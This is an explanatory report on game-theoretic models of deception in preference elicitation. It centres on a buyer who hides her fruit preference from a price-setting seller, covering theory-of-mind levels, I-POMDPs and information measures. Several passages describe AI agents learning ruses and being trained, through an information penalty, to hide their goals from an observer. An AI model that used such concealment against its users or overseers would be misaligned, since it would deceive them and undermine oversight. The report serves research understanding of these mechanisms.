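# How theory of mind enables manipulation in preference elicitation

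## Learning what someone wants when interests partly conflict

A house buyer who has found the home she wants will often act unimpressed. The seller sets his price partly by how keen she looks, so she may pay less if she looks less keen than she is. The seller is engaged in preference elicitation, which means finding out what someone wants by asking or by observing their choices. To mislead him deliberately, the buyer needs some idea of how he will interpret her behavior. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind, which means representing what another agent believes, wants and intends, and using this to predict or influence that agent's behavior.

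*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) turns the same house-buying example into a small formal model. A buyer makes a choice in front of a seller, who then sets prices. The model draws on game theory, machine learning and psychology.

### Partly shared interests

Suppose the buyer would pay up to 320,000 and the seller would accept anything above 280,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, but within that range, every thousand the buyer saves is a thousand the seller loses. This is a mixed-motive game, an interaction in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *VS-Bench* (2025), a collection of test games for AI models, distinguishes mixed-motive games from cooperative games, in which all agents share one objective, and competitive games, in which each agent's objective strictly contradicts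 the others'. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), another such collection, instead uses a scale from pure teamwork to pure conflict. Its real-world examples include supply chains, joint ventures and licensing arrangements.

Where a situation falls on that scale affects what the buyer wants the seller to know. If they shared a bank account, she would tell him what the house is worth to her. *ℵ-IPOMDP* by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), a later paper from the same research group, makes the general point that agents with a shared goal have no incentive to hide or falsify information. In pure conflict, she would want him to learn nothing he could use. In an actual sale, she wants him to know that she is a serious buyer (otherwise he may sell to someone else), but not that she would pay up to 320,000.

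### Asking and observing

The seller can ask the buyer what the house is worth to her, or he can watch what she does. Her answer is also a choice, because she decides what to say. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies this idea to robots that learn what people want, treating every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. If a robot shows someone two routes and asks which is better, the options are explicit. If the person demonstrates a route, the options are all the routes they could have demonstrated. Switching the robot off is also a choice, since the person could have left it running. People reveal some of what they want on purpose and some unintentionally. In both cases, the learner has to make assumptions about what the options were and how the person chooses among them.

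For the picking, Jeon and colleagues use softmax choice, a rule under which people choose better options more often but not always:

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta V_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta V_j)}$$

Here $V_i$ is the value of option $i$ to the person, and $\beta$, an inverse temperature, controls how closely choices follow values. At $\beta = 0$ all options are equally likely, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost always chooses the best one.

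*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that observers cannot work out both what someone wants and how she chooses from her behaviour alone, however long they watch. The paper splits behaviour into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can be chosen that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. A buyer who walks away from a house may be a competent planner who dislikes it or a perverse planner who loves it. The paper also argues that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original.

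They were concerned with human irrationality. The house buyer raises a related problem even if she is perfectly rational, because her planner takes the seller into account and the seller may assume that it doesn't.

### One inference, worked through

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's preferences from its actions, given an assumption about how the agent chooses. (Ordinary reinforcement learning goes from rewards to behaviour.) Alon, Schulz and colleagues give the example of a coworker who walks three blocks to a fancy café even though the office has a free coffee machine. She presumably thinks highly of the café's coffee.

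Here is a single step of the calculation for the house, with invented numbers. The seller thinks the buyer is either keen or lukewarm, with even odds. A second viewing would cost her an afternoon, which we can call 3 units. The viewing is worth 6 units to a keen buyer and 1 to a lukewarm one, so the net value of coming back is +3 or −2, against 0 for staying at home. With $\beta = 0.5$, the softmax rule says that a keen buyer comes back with probability 0.82 and a lukewarm one with probability 0.27. She comes back. Bayes' rule then gives

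$$P(\text{keen} \mid \text{returns}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.82}{0.5 \times 0.82 + 0.5 \times 0.27} \approx 0.75$$

and the seller moves from 50% to 75%. Had he assumed less noisy choices, with $\beta = 2$, the same visit would have taken him to 98%.

Now suppose that she is keen but stays at home anyway. The same calculation, with $\beta$ back at 0.5, lowers the seller's probability that she is keen from 50% to 20%. His arithmetic is correct, but his probabilities describe a buyer who goes to a viewing if it is worth the afternoon, and this buyer was thinking about what he would conclude. She gave up a visit with a net value of 3 units, and whether that was worthwhile depends on how far his price falls. Alon, Schulz and colleagues describe most inverse reinforcement learning as naive in this sense, because it assumes that the observed agent pursues its immediate reward without considering the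 observer.

### Levels of theory of mind

Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, trace the modern idea of theory of mind to Premack and Woodruff's 1978 work on chimpanzees. One familiar test involves a bag of popcorn with the label "chocolate". Sam has read the label and can't see inside. What does Sam think is in the bag? Anyone who answers "chocolate" has kept Sam's belief apart from their own. Bayesian models of theory of mind treat this sort of attribution as planning in reverse, which is what the seller did above, so he already has a theory of mind, though a shallow one. Gurney and Marsella complain that such models usually take beliefs as given and don't derive them from what a person has seen and heard. I think of that as a gap in the general theory more than in this application

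, where the seller's belief follows from one choice that both parties saw.

The buyer who stays at home goes a step further by modeling the seller's model of her. Alon, Schulz and colleagues number these steps from −1, for an agent with no model of the other party. Each higher level models an agent exactly one level below. Buyers and sellers alternate, so buyers get the odd numbers and sellers the even ones.

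| Level | Who | Model of the other | In ordinary speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Buyer | None | "I like this house, so I'll go and see it again." |
| 0 | Seller | Level −1 buyer | "She came back, so she must like it, and I'll hold out for more." |
| 1 | Buyer | Level 0 seller | "If I go back he'll hold out for more, so I'll stay at home." |
| 2 | Seller | Level 1 buyer | "She'd stay at home even if she loved it, so her absence tells me little." |
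| 3 | Buyer | Level 2 seller | "He has stopped trusting my absence, so I need something he still trusts." |

All the buyers in the model have the same reward function, and so do all the sellers. If a level 1 buyer behaves differently from a level −1 buyer with the same tastes, the difference comes from how the level 1 buyer models the seller.

Strict nesting of this kind makes every agent certain about whom it faces. The level 2 seller can't entertain the possibility that the buyer is at level −1 and that her absence means what it seems to mean. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed an alternative. Their step 0 players choose at random, and a step $k$ player expects a mixture of all the lower steps, in the proportions in which those steps actually occur. If $f(h)$ is the share of step $h$ players in the population (Camerer and colleagues assume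 a Poisson distribution), then a step $k$ player believes that the share is

$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)}$$

for each $h$ below $k$, and zero for everyone else.

A guessing game shows the difference between strictly nested reasoning and the cognitive hierarchy. Players pick numbers from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Step 0 players average 50, so step 1 players guess 33. A strictly nested step 2 player expects everyone else to guess 33, and so guesses 22. In the cognitive hierarchy, with a population mean of 1.5 steps, a step 2 player expects 40% of the others to be step 0 and 60% to be step 1, so they predict an average of about 40 and guess about 27. Full equilibrium reasoning leads to a guess of zero, while groups in the laboratory typically average between 20 and 35. Across 24 data sets from this game, the median estimate of the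 mean number of steps was 1.61, and Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a reasonable value for many other games.

They concede that strict nesting fits the data about as well. They object that a strictly nested player's picture of the population gets less accurate at higher steps, whereas in the cognitive hierarchy it gets more accurate. A suspicious seller with strictly nested beliefs may therefore see cunning in a buyer who has none. Steps also don't correspond directly to levels. A step 0 player chooses at random, but a level −1 buyer follows her own preferences and ignores the seller, so a mean of 1.5 steps doesn't put people halfway between levels 1 and 2.

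### Planning through another mind

A buyer who plans ahead has to weigh what she gives up now against what she will gain later from changing the seller's belief. The usual framework for planning under uncertainty is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. An agent that can't see the true state assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these after each observation, and picks the action with the best expected long-run reward. In the standard example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening for a growl loses 1 and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. With one move left, opening a door is better than listening only if the agent is more than 90% sure the prize is behind it.

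If somebody else is also opening doors, a POMDP can represent that person only as noise in the environment. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) replaces the noise with a model of that person. In its interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, an agent is uncertain about other agents' preferences and beliefs as well as about the world, and it updates both kinds of uncertainty together. The framework also assumes that no agent can directly observe another's model or directly change it. The second assumption rules out what the paper calls "mind control". An agent can change what another believes only by doing something the other will observe, so the house buyer can influence the seller's belief only through her own behaviour.

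Beliefs about beliefs can nest forever, which nobody can compute, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also define versions that stop at a finite level. These still take a lot of computation. With $M$ candidate models at each level, an agent at level $l$ has to solve on the order of $M^l$ ordinary planning problems. It may also fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent, because it would have to model that opponent's model of it. Alon, Schulz and colleagues use a narrower version of the framework, in which an agent considers only models one level below its own, while Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi allow models at every lower level. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also number the levels differently. Their level 0 agent treats the other party as noise, which makes it closer to level −1 here.

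### Where the question comes from

Nitay Alon developed this line of work at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. His doctoral summary, *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), lists three results: the 2023 model of manipulation in preference elicitation, evidence that agents can harm themselves by over-mentalising (attributing more strategic intent to another agent than it has), and a defence for agents that can tell something is wrong but not what. He mentions moving from strict levels to the cognitive hierarchy as a possible next step, but warns that this would still take a lot of computation.

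Alon, Schulz and colleagues attribute the deception in their 2023 model to theory of mind combined with rewards that set the two agents against each other. They reject the reading that theory of mind alone makes agents deceitful. The level −1 buyer would gain as much from a lower price as the level 1 buyer would, but she hides nothing because she doesn't connect her choice with the price that follows.

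But hiding may not require a model of anyone's mind. Alon, Schulz and colleagues point out that AI systems have learned ruses by trial and error, without an explicit model of the opponent, and that Strouse and colleagues got agents to conceal their intentions by rewarding concealment directly. Alon, Barnby and colleagues call theory of mind the necessary mechanism for deception, but this partly follows from their definition, which requires the deceiver to reason more deeply than the victim. Definitions can't settle what the ability to model other minds adds when an agent already has an incentive to mislead.

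## The buyer–seller model, level by level

The 2023 paper by Alon and colleagues replaces the house with a fruit shop and reduces the haggling to three moves.

### The game

An apple lies at the end of one aisle and an orange at the end of the other. The buyer walks to one of them and eats it for free, though every step takes a unit of effort. The seller watches, knowing how far away each fruit was but not how much she likes either. He then sets a price for each fruit, and she has to buy and eat one. Dayan (2023), one of the model's creators, compares the seller to an "evil Amazon in the sky" in *Mindgames*, a lecture on the model.

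Let $r(i)$ be what fruit $i$ is worth to the buyer, $d(i)$ its distance and $m(i)$ its price. If she walks to fruit $i_1$ and later buys fruit $i_3$ (the seller's pricing is the move in between), her total utility is

$$U_B = r(i_1) - d(i_1) + r(i_3) - m(i_3)$$

and the seller's is the price he receives, $U_S = m(i_3)$. They play once, so neither can learn about the other from earlier visits.

For simplicity, Alon and colleagues make the two values sum to 10, and likewise the two distances and the two prices. One number then describes each pair, and from here on $r$, $d$ and $m$ without brackets refer to the apple. A buyer who values apples at 7 values oranges at 3, so no buyer can value both highly. Unlike the house buyer, who hid how keen she was, the fruit buyer can only hide which fruit she prefers and by how much.

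The rule also means that the buyer never has to buy at a loss. Buying the apple leaves her with $r - m$, and buying the orange leaves her with $(10 - r) - (10 - m) = m - r$. One of these is always zero or more, so her better option earns her $|r - m|$, the distance between the seller's price and her taste. The seller wants the price as close to her taste as possible, on the side where she still buys her favourite. Both want her to end up with the fruit she prefers, because it is worth more, but they disagree about who should get the value.

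### A buyer who ignores the seller, and a seller who believes her

The level −1 buyer takes each decision separately, as though the walk had nothing to do with the price. She compares $r - d$ for the apple with the same difference for the orange and makes a softmax choice. Because everything sums to 10, her probability of walking to the apple simplifies to

$$P_{-1}(\text{apple} \mid r, d) = \sigma\big(2\beta(r - d)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

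With $\beta = 0.5$, the value used in the published simulations, this simplifies to $\sigma(r - d)$. If the apple is 3 steps away and worth 4 to her, she walks to it 73% of the time. If it is worth 3, she is indifferent. At the till she applies the same rule with the price in place of the distance.

The paper's text and formulas treat $\beta$ as an inverse temperature, but the caption to the plotted policies calls it a temperature, which would make the choices less noisy. One reported result fits the caption better. Alon and colleagues write that a level 0 seller would expect a buyer who values apples at 6 to take an apple 5 steps away with probability almost 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula gives 73% if $\beta$ is an inverse temperature and 98% if it is a temperature. The worked numbers below treat $\beta$ as an inverse temperature, so the published curves may be sharper than these numbers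 suggest.

The level 0 seller performs inverse reinforcement learning on this buyer. He starts with a flat prior, meaning that he thinks every $r$ from 0 to 10 is equally likely, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$p_0(r \mid \text{apple}) \propto P_{-1}(\text{apple} \mid r, d)\; p(r)$$

Then he looks for the best price. For each candidate price he multiplies the price by the chance that she would pay it, averaged over what he now believes about her taste:

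$$m_0^* = \arg\max_m \int m \; P_{-1}(\text{buys apple} \mid r, m)\; p_0(r \mid \text{apple})\, dr$$

The printed formula omits what he earns if she buys the orange instead, although his utility includes it. He sets prices without any randomness, so anyone who can reproduce the calculation can predict them.

This works well against a level −1 buyer. If she walks 8 steps for an apple, it is probably worth at least 8 to her, so the seller charges slightly less than 8. He charges more the further she has walked.

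The seller learns more about the buyer's tastes when she takes the farther fruit. Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange is 9 steps away. Before she moves, his estimate of her taste for apples is 5. If she takes the apple, the estimate rises to only about 5.5, because almost anyone would take a fruit that close. If she walks past it to the orange, his estimate drops to about 1.4, so he thinks oranges are worth about 8.6 to her and prices them to match.

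### The level 1 buyer plans ahead

The level 1 buyer knows all this. Before she walks anywhere, she imagines taking the apple, runs the level 0 seller's update and pricing in her head, predicts what she would buy at those prices, and adds up both stages. Then she does the same for the orange. The value she gives to a first choice $i_1$ is

$$Q_1(i_1) = r(i_1) - d(i_1) + \sum_{i_3} P\big(i_3 \mid m_0^*\big)\,\big[r(i_3) - m_0^*(i_3; i_1)\big]$$

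where $m_0^*(i_3; i_1)$ is the price that the level 0 seller would put on $i_3$ after seeing her take $i_1$. Her first choice is a softmax over these values. At the till she behaves exactly like a level −1 buyer, since there is nobody left to influence. And if the seller's prices didn't depend on her walk, the sum would come out the same for both fruits and she would walk like a level −1 buyer too.

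They do depend on it, and the simulations show her policy changing in several places. When the apple is within about 2 steps, she takes it however little she likes it. Alon and colleagues explain that she wants to convince the seller that she prefers apples, so that the orange will be cheap later. Dayan describes the same behaviour as avoiding the expression of a strong preference for oranges. Dayan's description fits the arithmetic better. Taking an apple 1 step away barely changes the seller's mind, but she gains by not letting him see her walk 9 steps to the orange.

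Her bluff is also hard to detect, because most buyers sincerely make the same choice. With the apple 1 step away, and ignoring noise, only buyers who value it at less than 1 would go for the orange if they weren't thinking about prices. Under the flat prior, that is a tenth of buyers, and the other nine tenths take the apple sincerely. The bluffers are the buyers who like oranges most, so they would pay the most if the seller found out their preference.

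When the apple is 7 steps away and the orange only 3, a level −1 buyer is indifferent between them if apples are worth 7 to her, and a level 1 buyer if they are worth about 7.5. A level 1 buyer who values apples at 7.4 therefore usually goes to the orange, which leaves her 0.8 units worse off than the sincere walk would. A level 0 seller who sees this lowers his estimate of how much she values apples from 5 to about 3.7. She has given him a false belief, whereas with the nearby apple she mostly kept him ignorant. Whether both count as deception depends on the definition.

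When the fruits are equally far away and the apple value is 6, she is about equally likely to take either one, whereas a level 0 seller would have been nearly certain that she would take the apple. Dayan calls the pattern in this middle region "a bit more bizarre" and doesn't explain it further.

The level 0 seller can't discover this. He considers many possible tastes but only one kind of buyer, so no evidence can persuade him that he faces a kind he can't represent. Alon and colleagues argue in *ℵ-IPOMDP* that this imbalance can't be solved directly, because it follows from the logic of finitely nested models. The 2023 paper connects the buyer's behaviour with Goodhart's law, which in its original form concerns people gaming the statistical regularities that authorities use to control them. Long walks were good evidence of strong tastes while buyers didn't know that sellers used those walks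 to set prices.

### The level 2 seller discounts what he sees

The level 2 seller keeps the same prior and uses the same kind of update. He only replaces the buyer in his formula:

$$p_2(r \mid \text{apple}) \propto P_1(\text{apple} \mid r, d)\; p(r)$$

When the apple is 1 step away, a level 1 buyer takes it whatever her taste, so $P_1$ is practically the same for every $r$. A constant drops out of Bayes' rule, so the seller's belief doesn't change, and the price he sets doesn't vary with the distance over this range. Alon and colleagues call this skepticism and compare it to deliberate ignorance, the practice of choosing to discard information. The comparison makes it sound more deliberate than it is, because the seller does update on the buyer's choice, but that choice carries no information.

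As the apple moves further away, bluffing takes more effort, so the buyer's choice becomes informative again. The seller raises his apple price with distance, but by less than he would if he assumed her choice reflected her true preference. Past the midpoint, his reasoning reverses because the orange is now nearer. He expects a buyer who is hiding her preference to take the orange, so he treats a walk to the apple as very strong evidence that the buyer really likes apples.

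In his 2026 summary, Alon writes that the buyer feigns interest in the item she prefers less to make the seller disregard her behaviour. In the 2023 equations, the level 1 buyer can't have this aim, because she plans against a level 0 seller, who never disregards her behaviour. A more sophisticated seller does disregard it, but the level 1 buyer doesn't anticipate this.

### The level 3 buyer is cornered

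The level 3 buyer repeats the level 1 calculation using the level 2 seller's prices. She finds very little to exploit. Her policy resembles the level 1 policy almost everywhere, with small changes when the two fruits are about equally far away. Dayan calls her the "cornered hacker" in *Mind Games*, the slides for a lecture on the same model.

She still takes the nearby apple, but for a different reason than the level 1 buyer, who took it to hide her preference from a trusting seller. The level 2 seller expects every buyer to take the apple, so a buyer who walked to the distant orange would reveal an unusually strong preference for oranges and be charged a high price for them. Economists use the term "pooling" for cases where agents with different preferences act alike, so that the action reveals nothing about which preference an agent has. Here the seller's suspicion helps sustain pooling,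 because it raises the price for a buyer who chooses the orange.

Alon and colleagues take this as a hint that the benefits of higher levels flatten out, at least in settings like theirs. They attribute much of the effect to the level 2 seller's cautious pricing. In his lecture, Dayan says that further recursion makes almost no difference, and adds that the buyer doesn't have much agency in this game because her only strategic act is one choice between two fruits. With that choice, she can only hide her taste or shift the point at which she switches fruit. A house buyer who can haggle for weeks and bring someone to advise her has more options, so the flattening may reflect the limits of this game more than a general feature of theory of mind.

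### Measuring concealment and suspicion

The paper reports policies, prices and three quantities from information theory that measure how much the buyer reveals and how far the seller believes her.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, $I(r; a_1)$ | The buyer's taste and her first choice $a_1$ | Highest at level −1; lower at levels 1 and 3, especially when one fruit is close |
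| KL divergence, $D_{KL}(p(r \mid a_1) \,\Vert\, p(r))$ | The seller's belief after and before the choice | Level 0 updates in every layout; level 2 doesn't update at all when the chosen fruit is very close |
| KL divergence, $D_{KL}(P_{k+1} \,\Vert\, P_{k-1})$ | The buyer that a level $k$ seller actually faces and the one he assumes | Large when level 0 faces level 1; much smaller when level 2 faces level 3 |

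Mutual information is how much, in bits, observing the choice reduces uncertainty about the taste. For the level −1 buyer with $\beta = 0.5$, it is about 0.54 bits when the fruits are equally far away and about 0.23 bits when the apple is 1 step away. A noise-free choice between two equally distant fruits would give exactly 1 bit. For the level 1 buyer, mutual information is practically zero when the apple is 1 step away, because she takes it whichever fruit she prefers.

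KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, so here it measures how much the buyer's choice changes the seller's belief. With the apple 1 step away, a level 0 seller's belief moves by about 0.05 bits if the buyer takes the apple and by about 1.44 bits if she takes the orange. He expects these choices 87% and 13% of the time, so his average update is 0.23 bits, the same as the mutual information. A seller's average update always equals the information in the buyer's choice when his model of her is right, but not when it is wrong. For example, the level 1 buyer reveals nothing by taking the nearby apple, but the level 0 seller still updates his belief.

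The published curve for this measure shows only how the seller updates after the buyer makes the more likely choice, the nearer fruit. That is the right case to check for skepticism, but the curve leaves out the buyer's walk to the distant fruit, from which the seller learns most.

A seller's belief can also change while his best guess stays the same. If he already suspected that the buyer liked apples and her choice agrees with him, he may simply become more certain. The KL divergence is then still above zero, and it is zero only if he treats the choice as uninformative. Alon and colleagues make this point to show that the measure would still work if the prior weren't flat.

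The remaining measure compares two policies. For a level 0 seller facing a level 1 buyer it is

$$D_{KL} = \sum_{a} P_1(a \mid r, d)\, \log_2 \frac{P_1(a \mid r, d)}{P_{-1}(a \mid r, d)}$$

The buyer who values apples at 6 is about equally likely to take either fruit when both are 5 steps away. If the seller expected her to take the apple with probability 0.73, the divergence is 0.17 bits. If he expected it with probability 0.98, it is 1.9 bits. KL divergence is large when a confident prediction is wrong, so it depends heavily on how noisy the choices are assumed to be. It would also help here if the paper were clearer about $\beta$.

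Alon and colleagues interpret this divergence as both the success of the buyer's ruse and the seller's error. It clearly measures the error, but it is a less clear measure of success, because a buyer who tossed a coin for every fruit would also diverge a long way from what the seller expects, without particularly benefiting. The buyer's gain from the ruse has to be measured using the utilities.

When the apple is between 3 and 3.5 steps away, the level 1 buyer's choices become more informative and the level 3 buyer's become less informative. Between 4 and 5 steps, the reverse happens. Alon and colleagues interpret this to mean that the level 3 buyer notices where the level 1 policy reveals information that a level 2 seller would use, and avoids revealing it. That is plausible, but the effect is small, and they say only that it might be stronger in a less constrained environment.

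Mutual information also doesn't distinguish hiding a preference from lying about it. If a buyer always did the opposite of what a level −1 buyer would do, her choices would carry as much information about her taste as honest ones. A seller who knew her habit could interpret them perfectly, but one who didn't would be badly misled. Low mutual information shows that a buyer is hiding something, but detecting that a seller has been misled requires comparing the policies.

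### Writing concealment into the reward

Alon and colleagues use information theory only to measure what their agents do. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, had already made it part of what an agent is trained to want. Their agent, Alice, knows which of two goals is worth a reward. A second agent, Bob, has to work it out by watching her. Alice trains alone, without Bob and without any model of him, to maximise

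$$J = \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] + \lambda\, I(A; G \mid S)$$

where $I(A; G \mid S)$ is the mutual information between her action and her goal, given where she is. ($\lambda$ replaces their $\beta$, which would clash with the softmax parameter.) A positive $\lambda$ makes Alice advertise her goal, and a negative one makes her hide it.

The algorithm compares what Alice does under her actual goal with a base policy, the average of what she would do under each goal. The KL divergence between the two, multiplied by $\lambda$, goes into her reward at every step. This pushes her to act less distinctively now and to steer towards positions where she can easily hide her goal later.

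In a 5 × 5 grid with the possible goals in the two top corners, the hiding Alice walked straight up for as long as she could before turning, which hid her goal without adding steps. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when he learned from her than from an Alice who advertised it. In another game, Alice can take a short path to a key that fits one door, or a longer path to a master key that fits both. Bob starts closer to the doors, so he wins if she reveals her goal early. An Alice without the extra term always took the short path, and Bob beat or tied her in nearly every episode. With $\lambda = -0.25$, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, and Bob then beat or tied her in much less than half of the episodes.

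These experiments are small. In the grid, Strouse and colleagues trained five Alices of each type and ten Bobs per Alice, and reported only the best Bob for each Alice, which is a sensible way to find out how well a capable opponent could do. But Alice never found the master key in half of the runs, so even a direct reward for hiding doesn't reliably produce it.

The level 1 fruit buyer and Alice both take a less convenient route to keep a secret, but for different reasons. The buyer hides her taste only where the seller would use it against her, and stops if his prices no longer depend on her choice. Alice hides her goal because the designer chose a negative $\lambda$, and she goes on hiding it even if nobody is watching. Alice's method has the advantage that it doesn't depend on guessing correctly how Bob thinks. If her actions carry no information about her goal, no Bob can beat chance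 by studying them, however sophisticated he is. The buyer's shifted point of indifference, by contrast, works only on a seller who doesn't know about it.

Alice has no model of Bob, but the designer had to know that Bob was a rival and that hiding would hurt him, and put this knowledge into the sign of $\lambda$.

### Whether reward and theory of mind are enough

Alon and colleagues place their work in what they call the "reward is enough" tradition, after a 2021 paper by Silver and colleagues. In this view, agents that only maximise reward will develop complex social behaviour without anyone designing it in. Alon and colleagues claim that deception and skepticism emerge from reward maximisation once the agents have theory of mind. The buyer's utility contains no term for lying or secrecy, but she still misleads the seller. The simulations are convincing on this point because a reader can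 follow every step from the utilities to the bluff.

The claim is conditional on the two sides' interests diverging, a condition Alon and colleagues had already attached to a first version of the model at a 2022 workshop. The simulations don't test that condition, since the seller's interests are the same in all of them. But the level 1 equation implies that if the seller used what he learned to make the buyer's favourite fruit cheaper, the same planning would lead her to advertise her taste, perhaps by walking further than she otherwise would.

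It is unclear how much theory of mind contributes to the manipulation, because a buyer who moves from level −1 to level 1 both gains a model of the seller and starts to look ahead from the walk to the purchase. Suppose a buyer looked ahead but, instead of a model of the seller's mind, had a list of the prices he sets after an apple and after an orange. She would have the same equation and make the same choices, knowing what the seller does but nothing about what he believes.

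Someone who had visited the fruit shop a hundred times could write that slip of paper from experience. Theory of mind lets the buyer write it on her first and only visit. The result supports the claim that a model of the seller can substitute for experience with him, which is narrower than a general link between theory of mind and deceit.

That model has to be very accurate, though. The level 1 buyer knows that she faces a level 0 seller with a flat prior, how noisy he thinks buyers are, and exactly how he sets prices. Real shoppers know none of this for certain. If the seller already believed that most customers strongly prefer oranges, taking the nearby apple would protect her much less. The seller relies on similar certainties, and a level 2 seller who meets a naive customer discards useful information. The paper mentions this danger but doesn't simulate it in the fruit shop. *(Mal)adaptive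 Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* examines it in repeated play.

The buyer also has to buy something, so a seller who overprices one fruit still sells the other. Her suspicion never loses him a customer, though it might in the house sale. Alon and colleagues suggest letting the seller choose where to put the fruit, and note that buyers should then be free to skip the shop. If buyers were naive, the seller would put the fruits at equal distances, where buyers' choices reveal most. Alon and colleagues also suggest asking how much a buyer would pay to hide her choice, which the seller sees for free in the present model.

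The paper describes how ideal agents would play. It contains no data from people and leaves open how closely humans or other animals follow the model. It also gives each agent a level without explaining how an agent would acquire one. On this point, Alon and colleagues mention scrub jays, which take precautions to protect their food stores after another bird has watched them, but only if they have stolen food themselves. The jays could have learned to imagine a thief's point of view from their own stealing, although the observation doesn't show what the birds represent.

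Computation also grows steeply with depth. With ten candidate models of the other agent, a level 1 agent has ten planning problems to solve and a level 3 agent has a thousand. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that planning of this kind is PSPACE-hard when the horizon is finite, which means no efficient general method is known. With an infinite horizon it is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. The fruit shop problem is tractable only because it is small enough for the buyer to list every possible future, with two walks, one set of prices after each, and two purchases. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that the best policy at higher levels cannot be computed accurately in reasonable time, and that earlier theoretical work stopped at level 2 in their numbering.

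Approximating second-order theory of mind may help. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026), which cites the 2023 model, lets an agent differentiate through its opponent's beliefs and adjust its behaviour step by step to shift those beliefs to its advantage. The paper also bounds how much an agent loses by using an approximate second-order theory of mind. The method could improve play in controlled mixed-motive games. In richer games with hidden roles, the results were sensitive to the scale of the adjustments and to the quality of the critic, the component that estimates how well play is going.

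## When misleading the seller pays: a worked case

When the level 1 buyer bluffs, she loses something on the walk but saves money on the purchase. In the 2023 model, both amounts depend on softmax choices and a numerical search for the best price, so it is hard to tell from the plots what determines which is larger. The case below removes the softmax noise so that the sums can be done by hand. This report introduces that simplification, and it is not a result from the 2023 paper.

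### One buyer, two walks

The apple is on the near side, $d < 5$ steps away, and is worth $r$ to the buyer. The orange is $10-d$ steps away and worth $10-r$. The buyer always takes the better option. The seller starts with a flat prior over $r$ and prices the fruit the buyer took to maximise his expected revenue from that fruit alone, as in the paper's printed formula. The other fruit costs 10 minus that price.

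A level −1 buyer takes the apple when $r$ is above $d$. A level 0 seller who sees her take it therefore learns only that $r$ lies between $d$ and 10. If he charges $m$ for the apple, she buys it when $r$ is at least $m$, so for any price above $d$ he expects to earn

$$\frac{m(10-m)}{10-d}$$

which is highest at $m = 5$. Both fruits then cost 5.

If she walks to the orange instead, he concludes that $r$ is below $d$, which makes the orange worth at least $10-d$ to her. He can charge $10-d$ and be sure of selling it. At higher prices the lost sales outweigh the extra money, because $m(10-m)$ falls as $m$ rises above 5.

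When $d = 2$ and $r = 1$, the buyer likes oranges a lot (9 against 1), and a level −1 buyer with her tastes would walk the 8 steps.

| | Walks to the orange | Takes the apple |
|---|---|---|
| Free fruit minus walk | 9 − 8 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Orange at the till | 9 − 8 = 1 | 9 − 5 = 4 |
| Buyer's total | 2 | 3 |
| Seller's revenue | 8 | 5 |
| Both together | 10 | 8 |

The bluff leaves the buyer 1 better off and the seller 3 worse off, a combined loss of 2. A lower price only moves money from the seller to the buyer, so the loss must come from her choice of fruit, because she walks 6 fewer steps but eats a fruit worth 8 less to her.

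She still buys the right fruit at the end, but online shoppers may buy a product that fits them worse in return for a possibly better price. *Strategic Inattention in Product Search* studies this trade-off, in which shoppers can search less so that the platform learns less about them.

### The condition for a profitable bluff

The same comparison works for any buyer whose $r$ is below $d$. Taking the apple cuts the price of her orange from $10-d$ to 5, a saving of $5-d$. On the walk she gets $r-d$ where she could have had $d-r$, so she sacrifices $2(d-r)$. Misleading the seller pays when

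$$5 - d > 2(d - r)$$

or equivalently when $r$ is above $1.5d - 2.5$. With the apple 2 steps away, that threshold is 0.5. Buyers with $r$ between 0.5 and 2 bluff. Those below 0.5 have the strongest taste for oranges, and they walk openly to the orange and pay 8, because an apple is worth so little to them that hiding costs more than it saves. If the apple is closer than about 1.7 steps, every buyer takes it.

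That cut-off is close to the 2 steps in the simulations by Alon and colleagues. With the apple 7 steps away, the noise-free version moves the buyer's point of indifference to 8, further than the 7.5 in their simulations. The noise-free version also doesn't reproduce their odd result for equally distant fruits. At $d = 5$ the price is 5 whichever fruit she takes, so a noise-free buyer gains nothing by bluffing. Presumably the noise in the full model causes their result.

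The condition also determines how much bluffing wastes on average. The buyer's sacrifice ranges from almost nothing when $r$ is just below $d$ to the whole price cut when $r$ is at the threshold. If tastes are uniformly distributed, bluffers give up half of what they save on average, as long as the threshold isn't below zero, which would cut the range short. So for every 2 units a level 0 seller loses to bluffing, buyers keep 1 and the other is wasted.

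### When the price lasts

Suppose the seller's price holds for $n$ purchases instead of one. The buyer makes her sacrifice once and collects the saving $n$ times, so the condition becomes

$$n(5 - d) > 2(d - r)$$

When the apple is 2 steps away, two purchases are enough to make every orange lover with $r$ below 2 bluff, including one who gets nothing from apples.

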